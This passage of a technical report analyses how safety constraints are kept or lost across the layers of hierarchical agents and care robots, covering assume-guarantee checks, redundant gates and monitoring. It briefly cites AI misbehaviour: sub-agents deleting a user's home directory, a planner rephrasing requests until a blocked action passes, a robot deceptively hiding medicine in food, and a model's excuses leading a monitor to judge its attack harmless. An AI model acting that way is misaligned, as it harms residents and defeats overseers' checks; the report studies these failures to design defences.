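Sutton and colleagues prove that switching early never lowers the expected reward, as long as the agent switches only when it estimates that a new choice is worth more than continuing. In one of their examples, an agent took 600 steps to reach its goal by travelling from landmark to landmark, but 474 when it could leave each option early and cut the corners. The best possible was 425. The proof covers only reward, so if the designers had placed those landmarks to keep a robot away from a staircase, cutting the corners could still take it along the edge.

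An interrupted option can also leave the agent in an awkward position, such as between two lanes. De Cooman and Suykens report that the car often abandoned lane changes in small experiments with interruption. They suggest penalizing the agent for each interruption. That would discourage indecision, but designers should exempt interruptions made for safety, or the agent will have a reason to continue into danger.

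### The care robot's options

The speed limit again belongs at the bottom level, here in a filter that checks each action, but the top level has to take the limit into account when it chooses deliveries.

The managers could put the rest-hours rule, with its exception for emergencies, in the start set of an "enter bedroom" option. For a robot that is already inside when rest hours begin, they could add a "leave the room" option that is always available.

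An agent can learn from a cost for deception only if something detects the deception, and a resident who doesn't know about the tablet in her dessert won't complain. Whichever level holds the constraint, the designers would need another way to detect deception, such as having nurses check what the robot has told residents.

### Which human-error predictions held up

The inertia in the small city caused slips in the strict sense, because the agent carried out an action it had not chosen. The researchers built the inertia in, so it can't be used to estimate how common slips are. But it shows that a check on the chosen action can't catch a slip that happens later. The earlier suggestion was to compare commanded and actual movement, while here a top level that kept more distance from the pedestrians reduced the harm.

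The comparison with people also led us to expect knowledge-based mistakes at the top of the hierarchy, and the subgoals behind obstacles fit this well. Rule-based mistakes are harder to assess. We expected them in the middle, but a shield with a wrong model would make them at the bottom. The tests gave these mistakes little chance to appear, because the researchers used correct rules and, in several cases, exact models. The tests showed no lapses either, but these agents have no written instructions to forget.

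Besanson's calculation resembles Reason's account, in which people cut corners because the gain is immediate and the harm rarely happens. Ascari and colleagues' results with larger penalties also fit Reason's doubts about harsher punishment. But an agent that learns only from a penalty hasn't learned a rule it could break, so its risky choices aren't violations in Reason's sense.

None of the predictions covered the robot that stays still or the agent that relies on its shield. Both can have an excellent safety record, and a tester would discover the robot's problem only by checking whether it completes its task, and the agent's only by turning off the shield in a simulation.

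## What goes wrong between layers, and does repeating a constraint help?

Reason's categories of slips, lapses and mistakes describe one person's errors, so they give little guidance on failures that begin where one layer hands work to another. Even if a planner chooses a reasonable goal and a controller carries it out correctly, the robot can still break a rule that never reached the controller. Putting the rule in both layers may help, but both copies can fail for the same reason.

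### Constraints lost on the way down

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot much like the one in this report's care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb residents during rest periods. Suppose its planner turns the first part of this instruction into the step "go to Room 12", which doesn't mention rest periods. If the robot is delayed and arrives during a rest period, the layer below will still take it into the room.

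Language-model agents are prone to this because they often delegate in ordinary prose. The sub-agents that deleted a user's home directory had lost their instructions this way. Bellay and colleagues advise giving data-heavy subtasks to specialised agents, which keeps the main agent's context short and its safety instructions effective, but each handover is another chance to leave a constraint out. They also recommend restricted languages for an agent's inputs and outputs, so that an outside program can verify them. For example, a care robot's message format could require a field for permitted hours, and a simple program could reject any message that left it blank.

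A constraint in the upper layer can also have no effect if that layer lacks accurate information about what the lower one does. Bellay and colleagues give the example of a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. A more realistic case would be a "prepare dessert" routine that crushes a tablet into the dish whenever the resident's record lists one.

### Harm from harmless steps

Bellay and colleagues use the term "mosaic actions" for harmless steps that add up to something forbidden. An autonomous vehicle forbidden to target civilians might still do so by carrying out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. A care home may allow its robot to crush tablets for residents who can't swallow them, to stir food and to deliver desserts. A gate that checks each action separately would approve all three, even when the robot uses them to hide a tablet in the dessert of a resident who has refused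 it.

A controller that keeps no memory can't detect the combination. A sequencer could, because it records what has happened, but somebody would have to write a rule for that combination. With 20 permitted actions there are 8,000 possible sequences of three, too many to review by hand. Bellay and colleagues suggest that before an agent starts, it should predict the consequences of its whole plan, including what would happen if a step failed, and check them against its policies. The deliberator would then do the checking, and the check would have all the weaknesses of prediction. It would also fail if no single plan contained all the steps, for instance if a kitchen robot crushed the tablet and a different robot delivered the dessert.

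### Failing cognizantly

A lower layer may correctly block an action while the layer above keeps sending the command. Learned agents had a similar problem when their top level chose subgoals that the lower level could not safely reach. If the upper layer is a language model, repeated attempts can be dangerous as well as wasteful, because the model may vary its request until the lower layer accepts one version.

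Gat wanted controllers to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they should detect any failure to do their job. He thought that code for a real robot could not be made free of failures, but that it could be written to detect all of them so that the layers above could respond. When Alfred was following a wall, for example, its controller ignored any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall, and stopped the robot if it had travelled two metres without a valid reading. Its sequencer put a time limit on each attempt to leave a room, and tried the next door if Alfred had not got out by then.

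For constraints, the report should also give the reason for the failure. Suppose the care robot reaches Room 12 with a glass of water at 14:10, ten minutes into rest hours:

1. The controller stops at the doorway and reports that a forbidden zone stopped it, not an obstacle.
2. The sequencer finds that the zone is closed until 15:00 and that no call button or fall sensor has gone off. It marks the delivery as forbidden until then, so that the routine can't restart, and passes this on.
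3. The deliberator moves the delivery to 15:00 and visits another room first. If the resident has drunk nothing all day, it asks the nurse.
4. The nurse can open the zone for this visit. The controller's rule still applies, but the doorway is no longer forbidden.

If the first report had been only "blocked", the planner might have treated the closed zone as a jammed door and looked for another way in. But an attacker who controls the planner can learn from a detailed report which exception to have it claim, which is another reason not to let the planner declare exceptions itself.

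Gat's demand is also hard to meet when the failure is in the sensor. When the Segway crossed its safety line, its estimated position stayed on the safe side, so its controller detected no violation to report.

### Promises between layers

Layers can also fail because each relies on another to check. A planner might send the robot through a crowded dining room because the controller avoids collisions, while the controller's engineers assumed the planner would never send it there at full speed.

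Assume-guarantee design makes such assumptions explicit. Each layer guarantees something to the next, provided that a stated assumption holds. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks for agents built on language models:

| Layer | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it can signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User layer, before the robot observes anything | An authorised person made the request | The plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no policy or ethical rule | To the user: approved, needs clarification or denied |
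| Operational layer, once sensor data arrive | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in certified conditions, and any part of the plan outside them is blocked | Upward: normal, degraded or going to a safe state |
| Functional layer, during movement | Certified conditions and a speed limit | No collision or excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation | Upward: normal, overridden or going to a safe state |

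The user layer also turns rules into numerical limits on speed, force and distance, and into lists of forbidden places, times and tasks. It passes these to the lower layers with the plan, which makes a constraint harder to lose. In the paper's example, the user layer rejects plans that enter rooms during rest hours without the caregiver's permission. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture, so the functional layer sends up a new obstacle map and the layers above revise the plan.

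Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe agents need at least three stages of checking because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Policies are known in advance, the state of the building is known only once sensors detect it, and the robot's exact motion is known only while it moves. This is a good argument against relying on a single early check, since nobody can establish beforehand that a corridor will stay empty. The claim that three is the minimum is less convincing, because they count any design that does the same checks with fewer parts as a hidden version of their three stages. This makes a counterexample almost impossible to find.

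They also require the robot to settle questions of policy and ethics before it observes anything. That works for a ban on cameras in bathrooms, but whether an answer would mislead a resident can depend on what she has just asked. The operational layer covers some social and privacy conditions, which only partly solves this problem.

Bensalem and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. Agents scored 68.4% on that benchmark for the safety of what they wrote, but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. Bensalem and colleagues accept that these results fit their argument but don't prove it. They did not build or test the whole design.

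They do work through an example with illustrative probabilities. The user layer keeps its promise 95% of the time. The operational layer keeps its own 94% of the time when the first promise holds, and the functional layer 96% of the time when both do. The chance that all three hold is

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

so about one run in seven would be unsafe in some way. If worn sensors cut the middle figure to 78.3%, the total falls to 71.4%, and raising the other two to 99% brings it back only to about 77%.

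These numbers show how the calculation works but shouldn't be used for anything else. Another exact formula in the paper should give the same answer, but it gives 82.6% because its inputs contradict the first set. A third figure, 83.0%, is supposed to be a lower bound but is higher than 82.6%.

### Slices with holes

The layers in the design above check different things, so every layer has to succeed, but when several layers guard against the same danger, only one has to. James Reason pictured such overlapping defences as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

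Some holes are active errors, such as a pilot's mistake during a flight, while others are latent, such as a mechanic's error that matters only in particular conditions. Latent holes are hard to find because the other slices cover them. If a care robot's controller keeps preventing collisions that its planner would have caused, there will be no accidents, and people will have no obvious reason to inspect the planner. Engineers can look for such holes by counting how often the controller intervenes.

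Another check helps to the extent that it catches what the existing ones miss. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of forbidden actions. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a camera that can't detect people in dim light. The shared cause defeats both checks for 5% of forbidden actions. For the other 95%, each check independently misses about 5.3%, and both miss about 0.3%. In total, about 5.3% of all forbidden actions get past both checks.

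| Number of checks | Forbidden actions missed if independent | Missed if half of each check's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third check is almost useless when all three share a cause of failure. It would be better to keep two checks and halve the misses that come from that cause. About 3.1% would then get through, even if each check still missed 10% overall.

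Layers can share many causes of failure. The test rover's neural network and its safety monitor used the same lidar. A manager who enters the wrong rest hours may enter them in both the planner and the gate. Two checks can also depend on the same misleading text, as when the Anthropic monitor that read Mythos 5's excuses classified the model's attack as harmless.

A shared language model is a particular concern because one misleading prompt could affect every layer that uses it. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models in different layers, but note that leading models are trained on much of the same data and that all the layers would still process the same plan. Their other suggestion, which is better for physical limits, is to have the functional layer use a separate mathematical model of how the robot moves. This model shares no parts with the language model.

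### How Google DeepMind's robots divide the work

Google DeepMind also uses the Swiss cheese picture. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* lists semantic, physical and operational safeguards for robots that use Gemini models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains the first two. Conventional controllers at the lowest levels handle physical limits, such as avoiding obstacles and keeping contact forces low. The model above them handles semantic limits, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Nobody could list all the semantic limits in advance, and a distance sensor can't detect them.

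*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) divides the upper part into two models. One plans and gives instructions, and the other turns the instructions into movement. The researchers compared a planner specialised for robots with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, on long tasks:

| Type of failure | General-purpose planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
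| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement model could not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

These are failures to complete tasks rather than breaches of constraints, but they show where errors arise. The general-purpose planner caused more than half of its system's failures, and a better planner halved the total. Movement failures also fell, perhaps because clearer instructions are easier to carry out. The failures in the second row occurred at the boundary between the layers, where the agent misjudged whether the movement model had finished.

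That judgement is still difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model Google DeepMind released in July 2026 was right 57.4% of the time when placing a robot's progress on a task in one of five bands. A planner that misjudges progress could order the next step while the robot is still holding a hot drink.

The upper model also has trouble with physical limits. A test called ASIMOV-2.0 gives a model a picture and a robot's physical limits, and asks it to point to the objects the robot may lift. In one example, each arm can carry 10 kg, the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and it can't lift anything over 20 kg. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested in 2025, including GPT-5, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. *Can AI Perceive Physical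 Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, adds that smaller models and those given less computation for reasoning typically did worse, which is a disadvantage when a limit must be checked quickly. Hansen and Xu report significant gains on following safety instructions since then, but a force sensor in the arm could check a load limit without any reasoning.

Google DeepMind nevertheless repeats one physical constraint at the top. Hansen and Xu found that the new planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. This check could help if the planner's camera recognises a person a simpler sensor has missed, but it can't replace the controller. When the planner had to identify when an event occurred in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, and a robot moving at 0.8 m/s would travel 77 centimetres in that time.

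The upper model also checks the lower one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls from the movement model. It also tests whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. A planner that did both reliably would be less likely to keep retrying a blocked action.

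### Choosing between fast and slow

A designer could call on the slow layer only when it is needed, instead of running every check on every action. SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") is a design for making that choice. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, 2021) describes fast solvers that rely only on past experience, slow solvers that reason and search, and a "metacognitive" module that decides when to use the slow ones.

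Every problem goes first to a fast solver, which takes the same time to answer regardless of the problem's size. The module then decides whether that answer is good enough. According to *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), it considers the fast solver's confidence, the resources available, the resources the slow solver is expected to use, and the expected reward for a correct answer from each solver. The design allows for cases where the slow answer is no better, which is consistent with De Neys's warning about human reasoning.

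*Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) applies SOFAI to planning, including problems about what other agents know, and uses conventional planning programs as the slow solvers. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the earlier work on planning and pathfinding as successful. It pairs a fast language model with a slower reasoning model and reports that the resulting system can outperform reasoning models. Earlier versions of SOFAI usually picked one solver for each problem, whereas this one lets the two work together.

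These results concern how well and how efficiently SOFAI solves problems, and they don't show that it would choose the right layer for an ethical constraint. Its use of confidence is especially worrying because Reason's "strong but wrong" errors occur when a familiar response seems to fit, so a fast solver could be most confident the first time a reliable rule fails. The module also weighs the resources needed for thinking against the expected reward, but a constraint is supposed to hold whatever the agent would gain by breaking it. A care robot could instead send every action involving medicine to the slow layer, however confident the fast layer was.

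### The costs of repetition

When checks run one after another, their delays add up. Three language model calls at 20 seconds each would make a resident wait a minute for an answer. Bensalem and colleagues limit their design to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks, though they note that some checks could run in parallel.

Adding gates also adds false alarms. The gate in the earlier example checked 10,000 actions, let one forbidden action through and wrongly blocked about 100 permitted ones. If a second, independent gate had the same error rates and either gate could block an action, almost no forbidden actions would get through, but the two gates would wrongly block about 198 permitted ones. If half of each gate's misses shared a cause, the second gate would prevent only about one violation in every 20,000 actions, while wrongly blocking nearly 200 more permitted actions. That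 might be worthwhile to prevent a fatal overdose, but probably not to prevent a breach of rest hours.

The designers could avoid most of these false alarms by blocking an action only when both gates flag it. But then a forbidden action would get through if either gate missed it, so two independent gates that each miss 10% of forbidden actions would together miss 19%.

Copies of a rule can also become inconsistent. Suppose the managers move rest hours from 14:00–16:00 to 13:00–15:00 and update the planner but not the electronic door locks. Between 13:00 and 14:00, only the planner keeps the robot out. Between 15:00 and 16:00, the locks block visits that the planner permits, so it may keep sending the robot back. Managers can reduce this risk by editing the rule in one place and having every layer copy it from there. Gat's advice that a controller's stored information should expire could also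 apply to these copies, as long as an expired copy doesn't leave the door open or keep help away from someone who has fallen.

Bensalem and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved, which is how to change the controller's limits safely while the robot is moving.

Finally, repetition can make it unclear who is responsible. The managers might rely on the planner to stop for people, while the planner's supplier expects the robot's builder to provide a certified controller. Google DeepMind's safety page warns that its models' detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes users responsible for using the models safely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses of the planner, including in healthcare. A care home would therefore need a different model for work like this, and would still have to name someone responsible for each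 constraint.

That person should test each copy in simulation with the others switched off, since a working copy can hide a broken one. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces the language model. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contracts between layers can stay the same after such a change, but the measured probabilities behind them no longer apply.
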